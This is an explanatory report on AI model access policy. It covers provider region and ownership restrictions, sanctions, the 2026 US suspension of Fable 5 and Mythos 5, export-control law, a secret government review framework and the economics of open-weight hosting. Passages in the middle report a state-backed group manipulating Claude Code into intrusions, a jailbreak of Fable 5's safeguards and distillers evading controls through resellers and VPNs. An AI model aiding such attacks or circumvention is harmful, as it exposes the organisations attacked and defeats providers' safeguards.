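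A country's risk depends largely on what it keeps under its own control. A health ministry can switch suppliers if it holds its own records in a standard format, has its own tests in local languages and has tried a second model on those tests. It loses that option if it hands all this to a single supplier in exchange for a data centre, even one in its own capital. The tests are probably the cheapest of these protections, and the ministry can also use them to check whether its current model is any good.

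## Why are some countries and companies shut out by providers?

Some governments and companies can't choose whether to depend on an American model, because the provider won't sell to them. More than 1.5 billion people live in China, Russia and Iran, where Anthropic does not permit use of Claude. Providers exclude some places because sanctions law requires it and others by choice. Since 2025, Anthropic has also excluded some companies in permitted countries because of who owns them.

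### How a supported-region list works

A supported-region list names the only countries and territories where a provider permits use of its models. The provider's contracts make the list binding. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to follow its Supported Regions Policy and to give accurate billing information. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's rules exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, whatever their nationality.

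Outside developers therefore have to think about where their end users are. Even if the company with the Spanish app is based in Madrid, it shouldn't use Claude to serve a learner in Moscow. OpenAI and Google had similar rules in 2025. OpenAI warned that it might block accounts that offered access outside its listed countries, and Google told developers to offer products built on its Gemini API only in its listed regions.

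A provider can check a customer's location from their internet address, the country of their payment card and, if it asks for one, an identity document. Each check has gaps. For example, a customer can use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a computer in another country, or buy access through a reseller that pays with its own card. An app's requests reach the provider through the developer's server, so the provider relies on the developer to keep out people in unsupported regions.

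Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), the company may ask for a government document and a selfie, and unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported region can prompt a check. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026) notes that the privacy terms for these checks, in force since July, cover individual subscriptions but not the developer platform or business plans. Developer and business customers have separate agreements with Anthropic.

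### Sanctions and choice

The providers' lists overlap heavily. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini API all left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Developers in places missing from Google's list might still have had access to Gemini, because the company suggested they try it through its cloud business, which has its own terms.

Sanctions explain only some of these exclusions. The United States has near-total embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, so an American company needs an exemption or a licence for most business there. US sanctions on Russia cover many banks, companies and officials and ban some services, but they don't forbid all dealings with ordinary Russians.

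Providers exclude China mostly by choice. The United States has no general embargo on China, and Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to a combination of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 filing, made before it sold shares to the public, that future US rules could restrict it from serving customers associated with China. This suggests that existing law did not already require a complete ban. China also blocks American chatbots and requires approval for public AI services, so a provider that wanted to sell there would need Beijing's permission.

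Providers can also exclude only part of a country. The Russian news site Life.ru reported that Anthropic's list leaves out the Ukrainian regions of Crimea, Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. The American embargoes of 2014 and 2022 covered the first three but not Kherson or Zaporizhzhia, so Anthropic appears to have gone further than the embargoes required.

### From blocking traffic to tracing owners

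OpenAI had never listed China as a supported country, but many developers there used its API anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI emailed some of them that it would take extra steps to block API traffic from unsupported regions, starting on 9 July. It was enforcing its existing rule more firmly. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, continued to serve eligible business customers in China from data centres outside the country.

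Blocking traffic by location doesn't stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which has a local address and bank account. In September 2025, Anthropic banned organisations controlled through ownership from places where it does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. The ban included any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reported that the ban also applied to customers who get Claude through a cloud company, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. The lawyer Nicholas Cook, quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

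On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a clarification of this policy in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), with effect from 12 November. It now excludes an organisation that meets any of four tests, as EconoTimes describes them:

- it is incorporated in an unsupported region;
- it has its headquarters there;
- people or organisations there own a majority stake in it;
- people or organisations there control it.

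Russian media reported this as a new ban on Russian companies, but Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported-regions page and found them identical. The rules also exclude employees of a company registered in an unsupported region, even if they work abroad. An engineer in Berlin who works for a Moscow bank can't use Claude, but these rules would not exclude a Russian citizen who works there for a German company. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) confirms that the ban on Russian-controlled companies applies regardless of their staff's nationality, and adds that it covers the API, cloud platforms and resellers.

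### Who controls the Singapore start-up?

Suppose a company headquartered in an unsupported region owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore. The parent's share of the start-up is 80% × 60% = 48%. If "indirectly owned" refers to this figure, the start-up is just under Anthropic's 50% threshold.

The 48% figure measures the parent's economic interest. If the start-up paid out $100 in profit and the holding company passed on its share, the parent would receive $48. But with 80% of the holding company's votes, the parent can normally choose that company's directors, who decide how it votes its 60% of the start-up. The parent can therefore choose the start-up's directors too, even though other shareholders own 52% of the economic value.

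The current text supports excluding the start-up because control is a separate test from ownership, and the parent controls every company in the ownership chain. The 2025 wording led to the same result. It banned organisations controlled from unsupported regions and gave majority ownership as one example of control, so a company less than 50% owned from such a region could still be banned.

US sanctions practice also assesses ownership one link at a time. Under Treasury guidance, if a sanctioned person owns 50% of one company and that company owns 50% of another, the second company is sanctioned too, even though the person's indirect stake in it is only 25%. Anthropic's policy is a contract term and need not follow Treasury guidance, but a lawyer would probably read "directly or indirectly" with this method in mind.

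The table applies Anthropic's tests to some other structures, assuming that votes match shares and that the start-up is otherwise eligible.

| Ownership from unsupported regions | Combined economic stake | Can one owner control the start-up? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of a holding company that owns 60% | 48% | Yes | Excluded |
| 90% of a holding company that owns 60% | 54% | Yes | Excluded |
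| 40% of a holding company that owns 60% | 24% | Not through ownership alone | Allowed, unless the owner controls the holding company some other way |
| Three unrelated investors with 20% each | 60% | No | Probably excluded, because together they hold a majority |

The last case could matter to a start-up that raised money from several Chinese funds, none of which controls it. Voting power may also differ from share ownership. If the founders of the first start-up hold special shares that let them outvote the holding company, the parent may have no control. Whether the start-up is shut out then depends on whether Anthropic multiplies the stakes along the ownership chain or checks each link separately. A start-up in that position should get Anthropic's answer in writing before it builds a product on Claude.

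### State compulsion and military use

Anthropic's first reason for the ownership rule is that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff prefer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. A provider is unlikely to learn of a secret order to one of its customers, so it has some reason to consider who could give such an order rather than wait for evidence of one.

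Ownership is a crude measure of this risk, though. Anthropic's rule treats a recipe app and a surveillance company the same if both have a Chinese majority owner, but allows a company with a 30% Chinese stake whose founders' families live in Beijing. A foreign government could also point out that American law can compel American providers. This helps explain why a third country might see the rule as one side's security policy and not a neutral safeguard, though it doesn't make Anthropic's concern about China wrong.

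Anthropic's second reason is that subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving hostile militaries and intelligence services. There is evidence that state-backed groups want the model. Anthropic told investors that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and that a few attempts succeeded. Anthropic reached this conclusion in September 2025, the month it announced the ownership rule. Zhou stresses that the attribution to a Chinese state-supported group is Anthropic's own.

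If the attribution is right, it is better evidence that providers have a reason to exclude some users than that ownership rules would stop them. Anthropic had already barred use from China, and spies do not sign up under their employer's name. An ownership rule is more likely to affect a military contractor's legitimate subsidiary that openly pays for access. No public data shows how often such subsidiaries have used Claude for military work.

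### Copying and evasion

The third reason is distillation, which Anthropic said could help companies under hostile control develop their own AI and compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This reason is partly commercial.

The largest distillation campaigns that Anthropic has reported took place in 2026, after the ownership rule, so the rule did not stop them. It excludes companies that describe their ownership honestly, but companies that want to copy Claude can still get access through false accounts, resellers and VPNs. Anthropic has admitted to investors that its export compliance measures have not always worked and that third parties have got around its controls.

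The ban still helps somewhat against copying. It lets Anthropic close a Chinese-owned customer's account on proof of ownership alone. Otherwise, Anthropic would first have to show that the customer was training a rival model, and by then the customer could have millions of replies. The ban also makes copying more expensive, since a company that could have bought ordinary access has to pay intermediaries and keep replacing accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much copying this prevents. Changes that make Claude's replies less useful for training seem better suited to the problem, because they work whoever the customer is.

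### The cost to ordinary users

Stricter enforcement also affects people with no connection to a state or a rival laboratory. EconoTimes collected users' reports of identity checks involving Chinese passports. One subscriber said that their passport had passed review but that Anthropic later revoked their access. Another passed a check on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and then lost their account. Others kept using Claude after similar checks. Some had paid for a year or longer, and some said the checks had interrupted their programming work. Meduza also reported complaints from Russian passport holders.

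Anthropic's published rules concern location and ownership, and a passport isn't proof of either. A Chinese citizen living in Toronto is eligible, but a Canadian living in Shanghai is not. Some of the people who lost access may have been in China or used a resold account, so these reports can't show how often Anthropic makes mistakes. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not published the number of checks or closures.

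A subscriber whom Anthropic cuts off by mistake can recover little money. Under its October 2025 consumer terms, payments are generally non-refundable, and Anthropic limits its total liability, where the law allows, to the greater of $100 or the previous six months' fees. People in unsupported regions have no claim at all, even if they oppose the government whose conduct led to the exclusion.

### Does exclusion help rival models?

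Critics of exclusion argue that it gives foreign competitors customers they would otherwise have had to win. This fits what happened in June 2024, when OpenAI announced its block and Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered Chinese developers free use of their models and help with switching. In June 2026, after the US government order against Fable 5, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that foreign customers would gradually move to homegrown models, which China has and Europe largely lacks.

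Customers who switch to a rival bring it money and feedback, but they do not necessarily speed up its technical progress. Chinese companies were investing heavily in AI before 2024, and their government already kept American chatbots out of the consumer market. The block probably affected software developers most, since they had been able to reach OpenAI's API despite the rules. Exclusion could also slow rivals if it made copying harder. The Decoder doubted that Anthropic's rule would have much effect in China either way until models trained on advanced foreign chips were well ahead of those that Chinese companies could train on domestic hardware.

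Chinese companies' continued efforts to reach Claude suggest that their own models did not fully replace it. Anthropic says two of them secretly passed their customers' questions to Claude. This weakens the claim that exclusion has already made rivals as good as Claude, but it doesn't show how good they would have been if Anthropic had sold to them openly. The evidence that exclusion loses sales is much stronger than the evidence that it speeds up rivals' progress.

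### How much revenue does Anthropic give up?

In September 2025, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $1.382 billion, an annual rate of about $5.5 billion. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the rule put roughly 4% to 5% of revenue at risk. The company is now about twelve times as large but has not published a newer estimate.

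EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reported a figure from Anthropic's share-sale documents. Customers who broke any of the company's usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its $33.242 billion in revenue from January to September 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This is not an estimate of revenue lost to regional restrictions, because it includes every kind of violation, with no breakdown by region, and counts money Anthropic earned before it restricted the accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) adds that Anthropic expanded its enforcement systems in August and September and expects the share to fall.

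Kommersant reported that Anthropic said it had tightened its policy because it needed to remove revenue from such customers before the share sale. Anthropic's announcement instead presents most of the changes as clarifications, and the ownership rule is a year older than the filing. But the company has a financial reason to enforce the rule. It warned investors that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its models, or even appearing to fail, could lead to regulatory action and lost business. Giving up the revenue is therefore some evidence that Anthropic takes the security risk seriously, but it is also partly a way to stay on good terms with Washington.

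## How far do governments now decide who gets access?

Until June 2026, American providers decided almost entirely for themselves who could use their models, within the limits of sanctions law. That month, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back the public release of its next models. The government had no AI-specific law to rely on, and it says that companies don't need permission to release a model.

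### The withdrawn rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and exempted weights that anyone could download. The rule also capped exports of advanced chips country by country. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation".

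The rule controlled transfers of a model's weights. A provider might have needed a licence to copy the weights to a data centre in São Paulo, but a developer there could still have sent prompts to a model in Virginia, because the weights don't move when a model answers.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump officials spent 2025 arguing against AI regulation. Cybersecurity Dive traces their change of mind to April 2026, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of argument within the administration about how strict to be.

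The text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a provider could:

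- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public waits longer if a limited preview follows. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

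The order also states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only prevents officials from using that section to require licences. A later clause preserves the powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that early review could reveal dangerous flaws sooner, but that a voluntary scheme would miss any provider that declined to take part. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers.

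### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Soon after the two models were released on 9 June, the government learned of the report by Amazon researchers on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if Anthropic had to withdraw the model.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence.

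At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national in the country, including its own employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company faced penalties if it didn't comply. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to do so.

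Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans that quickly. An American internet address or payment card doesn't show that a customer is a citizen, and the company often can't identify an outside developer's end users, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Outside developers had to find out quickly whether they were affected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check every tool that could call the models, including software that automatically adopts the newest version. Such software might have switched a company to Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it. Even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans, a developer in Texas might have had to check the nationality of its staff and all its end users.

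### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every provider would more or less stop new releases, since nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

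Anthropic's later finding that weaker models could do the same work supports this, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government has published no technical evidence in reply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not "a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required.

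On the public evidence, this jailbreak did not justify a worldwide shutdown. But the government may have had a broader reason. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. That argument doesn't depend on any one jailbreak and would apply equally to another company's model with similar abilities.

### What Anthropic agreed to

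On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it.

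The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic said that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown is harder to explain, but this is Anthropic's account of their opinion.

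Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments:

- give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
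- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them threat reports before publication;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
- help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic and the government negotiated in private, and the resulting commitments bind only Anthropic. Other providers can read the commitments but can't tell which ones led the government to lift the controls.

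### Does answering a foreigner's prompt count as an export?

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design to a German colleague on a work visa, the law treats this much as if the engineer had sent the design to Germany. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents.

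The table applies the June letter, as reported, to five possible users of Fable 5.

| User | Did Anthropic need a licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Texas | No | Neither the person nor the place is foreign |
| German with permanent US residence, in Texas | No | Counts as a US person |
| German on a work visa, in Texas | Yes | Deemed export to Germany |
| Hospital in Toronto | Yes | Export to Canada |
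| US citizen in London | Probably | The letter covered any location abroad |

It is harder to say whether someone who uses a model through an API legally receives any controlled technology, because they see its answers but never its weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the export-control bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

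Commerce has two possible replies. One is that a foreign company could rebuild much of the model by distilling its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to laboriously converting a compiled program back into readable source code. The deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs even though they can be converted this way, so the possibility of copying a model is probably not enough to bring access to it under the rule. The other reply, which Rozenshtein considers, is that some answers may themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak basis for denying foreign users help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

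The letter's stated grounds also fit the ban poorly. Commerce relied partly on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it applied the ban to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law gives Commerce broader power but doesn't settle whether access is an export.

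The government's case is strongest as it applies to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include the researchers best able to fix a jailbreak.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on whether Commerce has the legal power to enforce such a directive. If none does, Commerce could send a similar letter to another provider while its authority is still unsettled.

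### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had planned an open launch. In late June, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

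Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but, according to Axios, had not expected the government to approve each customer.

OpenAI complied with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. But it objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, arguing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

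Government testers examined the models while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and the models went on general sale on 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account in *Scoop*, Axios' report on the decision, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

This may be legally correct, since OpenAI received a request, not an order, and could have refused. But it had just seen the government force a rival's best models off the market after that rival reportedly turned down a request. A week after GPT-5.6 went on sale, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they didn't follow the process in the June order. A provider that had spent heavily on a new model would be unwise to treat the next request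 as optional.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. In some ways it is worse for providers than a formal licence, because a licence applicant can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, and a company has no refusal to challenge if the White House says it never refuses permission.

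### Who picks the early users?

In July, CNBC reported that officials would go further and choose which companies could use new models early. Quartz (2026), summarising the report, describes a programme called Gold Eagle that would require providers to get US government approval before bringing partners into a launch. According to Constantin (2026), the requirement covered the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House again replied that companies make these decisions themselves.

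CNBC relied on anonymous sources, but their account fits earlier events. The government had already approved the first companies to use GPT-5.6 and the American organisations that regained access to Mythos 5. The June order also provides for officials to help choose trusted partners. It is less clear whether officials can veto a partner the provider wants, which is the most important question about the programme for an applicant.

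### A framework that most people can't read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August, officials presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies agreed to it.

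Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's contents from sources and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. Providers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the provider's staff have limited use of it. The limit on staff use would address the risks of internal use, which most release policies miss.

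Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their makers a delay, but some makers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. It also means the framework does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

Several groups have tried to get the text published. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A coalition from the left and right also asked for publication, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In mid-September, the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government also agreed that month to produce key documents.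 In early November it declined to do so, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy makes sense, because providers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish what makes a model covered, how long a review lasts and how a company can object. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a measure of computing power or ability, so that providers know whether to expect a review.

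### China's draft controls

China has proposed AI export controls that would not affect most foreign users. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

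A developer in Nairobi who uses a Chinese model through its API would therefore notice no change, but a Kenyan ministry that wanted to run a restricted model on its own computers might have to wait for Beijing's approval. In this respect, the draft is closer to the withdrawn American rule on weights than to the June directive, which restricted use itself.

The API exemption would make foreign developers' access more predictable, but it applies only to these controls. Beijing could still restrict a provider in some other way, just as Washington used export law ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing.

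### The case for government control

A provider collects the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Suppose launching a month early earns a provider $500 million but creates a 1% chance of a cyberattack that costs hospitals, banks and power companies $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the gain. The provider might still launch, even if it estimated the risk honestly, because it would pay only a small part of that damage.

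Governments also know things that providers don't, such as which networks foreign spies have already entered. They can delay a release while the owners of important systems fix them. If a rule applied to every company, Anthropic would have less reason to fear that pausing would only put it behind careless rivals.

Even some critics of the June directive accept this. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, called government involvement "super important" if it balances safety with broad access.

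### Secrecy, favouritism and allies

Most of the objections concern how the government has used its power. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Outside developers are in an even worse position than providers, because they can lose access to a model in an evening without having taken part in the talks.

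Secret decisions also make favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the June directive came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented it as proof that the Pentagon had been right. This gives Anthropic's supporters some reason to suspect a grudge. But within two weeks the government had restricted OpenAI's next release as well, which suggests officials were worried about the technology and not only about Anthropic. OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own, perhaps because OpenAI cooperated sooner. Without the government's records, outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

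Favouritism could also affect the choice of early users. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but if the list of trusted partners stays secret, rivals and voters might never find out.

The administration wants other countries to build on American AI, but Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that cutting them off without warning discourages this. Foreign defenders also lost more than American ones, since Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its international Glasswing partners when Fable 5 returned. Those partners' systems are no safer from attack than American ones. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the secret framework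 stops providers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute might no longer be able to test American models before release, as it did with Fable 5.

The shutdown may have done little to hinder attackers, since they could use other models to find the flaws described in the Amazon report. It probably did more to hinder those who hoped to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its stronger abilities, but nobody has shown that any had succeeded.

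### What would a statutory process look like?

In its reply to the directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more specific proposal two days earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he wants mandatory tests by qualified third parties for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government could then block a model if the testers found its risks unacceptable, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

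Anthropic would benefit from some versions of Amodei's proposal that government block dangerous AI, because it can pay for extensive testing more easily than a new competitor can. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its lead. A law could reduce this advantage by applying only to models above a high level of ability and by paying for small companies' tests.

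The Atlantic Council sets out how emergency powers might work. Congress would require public criteria, a notice period and a right of appeal. Government evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess models, and the export-control bureau could restrict a model only after those evaluators made a written finding. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

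Under these rules, the June directive would probably have failed, because the public evidence consisted of a researcher's demonstration and showed no broad harm under way. But the same standard could stop the government from acting in a much more serious case. If testers found a jailbreak that let anyone use Fable 5 to attack power grids, officials would have to wait until somebody used it. A law could instead allow a short suspension when serious harm is likely and imminent, and require evidence of actual harm or a continuing threat to extend it.

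The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with evaluators if what they share can lead to a ban. Anthropic has promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and a law that punished it for doing so would give the next provider a reason not to report them. Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, found this jailbreak, so a reporting system would also need to protect people who test other companies' models.

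## Does releasing the weights serve outside developers better than an API?

A company running a downloaded model could have kept working through the June 2026 shutdown, because neither a provider nor a government can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Running a model takes money and labour, so an API is cheaper and easier for most small developers, but a company with heavy traffic, sensitive data or a service that must not stop has good reason to hold the weights. Releasing the weights also helps developers who never download them, since several hosting companies can then sell access to the same model and compete on price.

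### When does hosting pay for itself?

A company that hosts a model pays for machines and staff every month, however little it uses them, and saves the API fee on every token. It breaks even at this volume:

**million tokens per month = monthly hosting cost ÷ saving per million tokens**

The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot's API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. If three quarters of the tokens are input, as with the study helper in Malawi, a million tokens through Moonshot's API cost $4.

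Hosting Kimi is expensive because of its size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, since all the parameters have to be in memory. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires ten processors with 141 gigabytes each. A company would probably rent two machines with eight processors each. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, the machines would cost about $35,000 a month, and part of an engineer's time would bring the total to $50,000. The table ignores differences in quality and assumes that each pupil uses 240,000 tokens a month, as in the English version of the earlier example.

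| API the company would stop using | Average price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Pupils needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol | $4 | 12.5 billion tokens | 52,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8 | 6.25 billion tokens | 26,000 |
| Claude Fable 5, at its June price | $20 | 2.5 billion tokens | 10,400 |

To reach 12.5 billion tokens, the machines would have to process about 4,800 a second, day and night. Pupils mostly do homework in the evening, so the company would need extra machines that sit idle until then. API discounts raise the break-even volume further. Moonshot charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input it has recently processed, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). If 500 of the 600 input tokens in each exchange are the same standing instructions, the average price falls to about $2.90 per million and the company breaks even at about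 17 billion tokens.

The rule also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which they often don't. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found that the model averaged about 150,000 output tokens per test task, against 31,000 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort. A developer who switched from Sonnet to Inkling for its low token price could easily pay more. Cost per finished task is a better measure. On its own coding tests, Amazon (2026) reported a cost per finished task of $1.41 for Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December, and $1.58 for Kimi.

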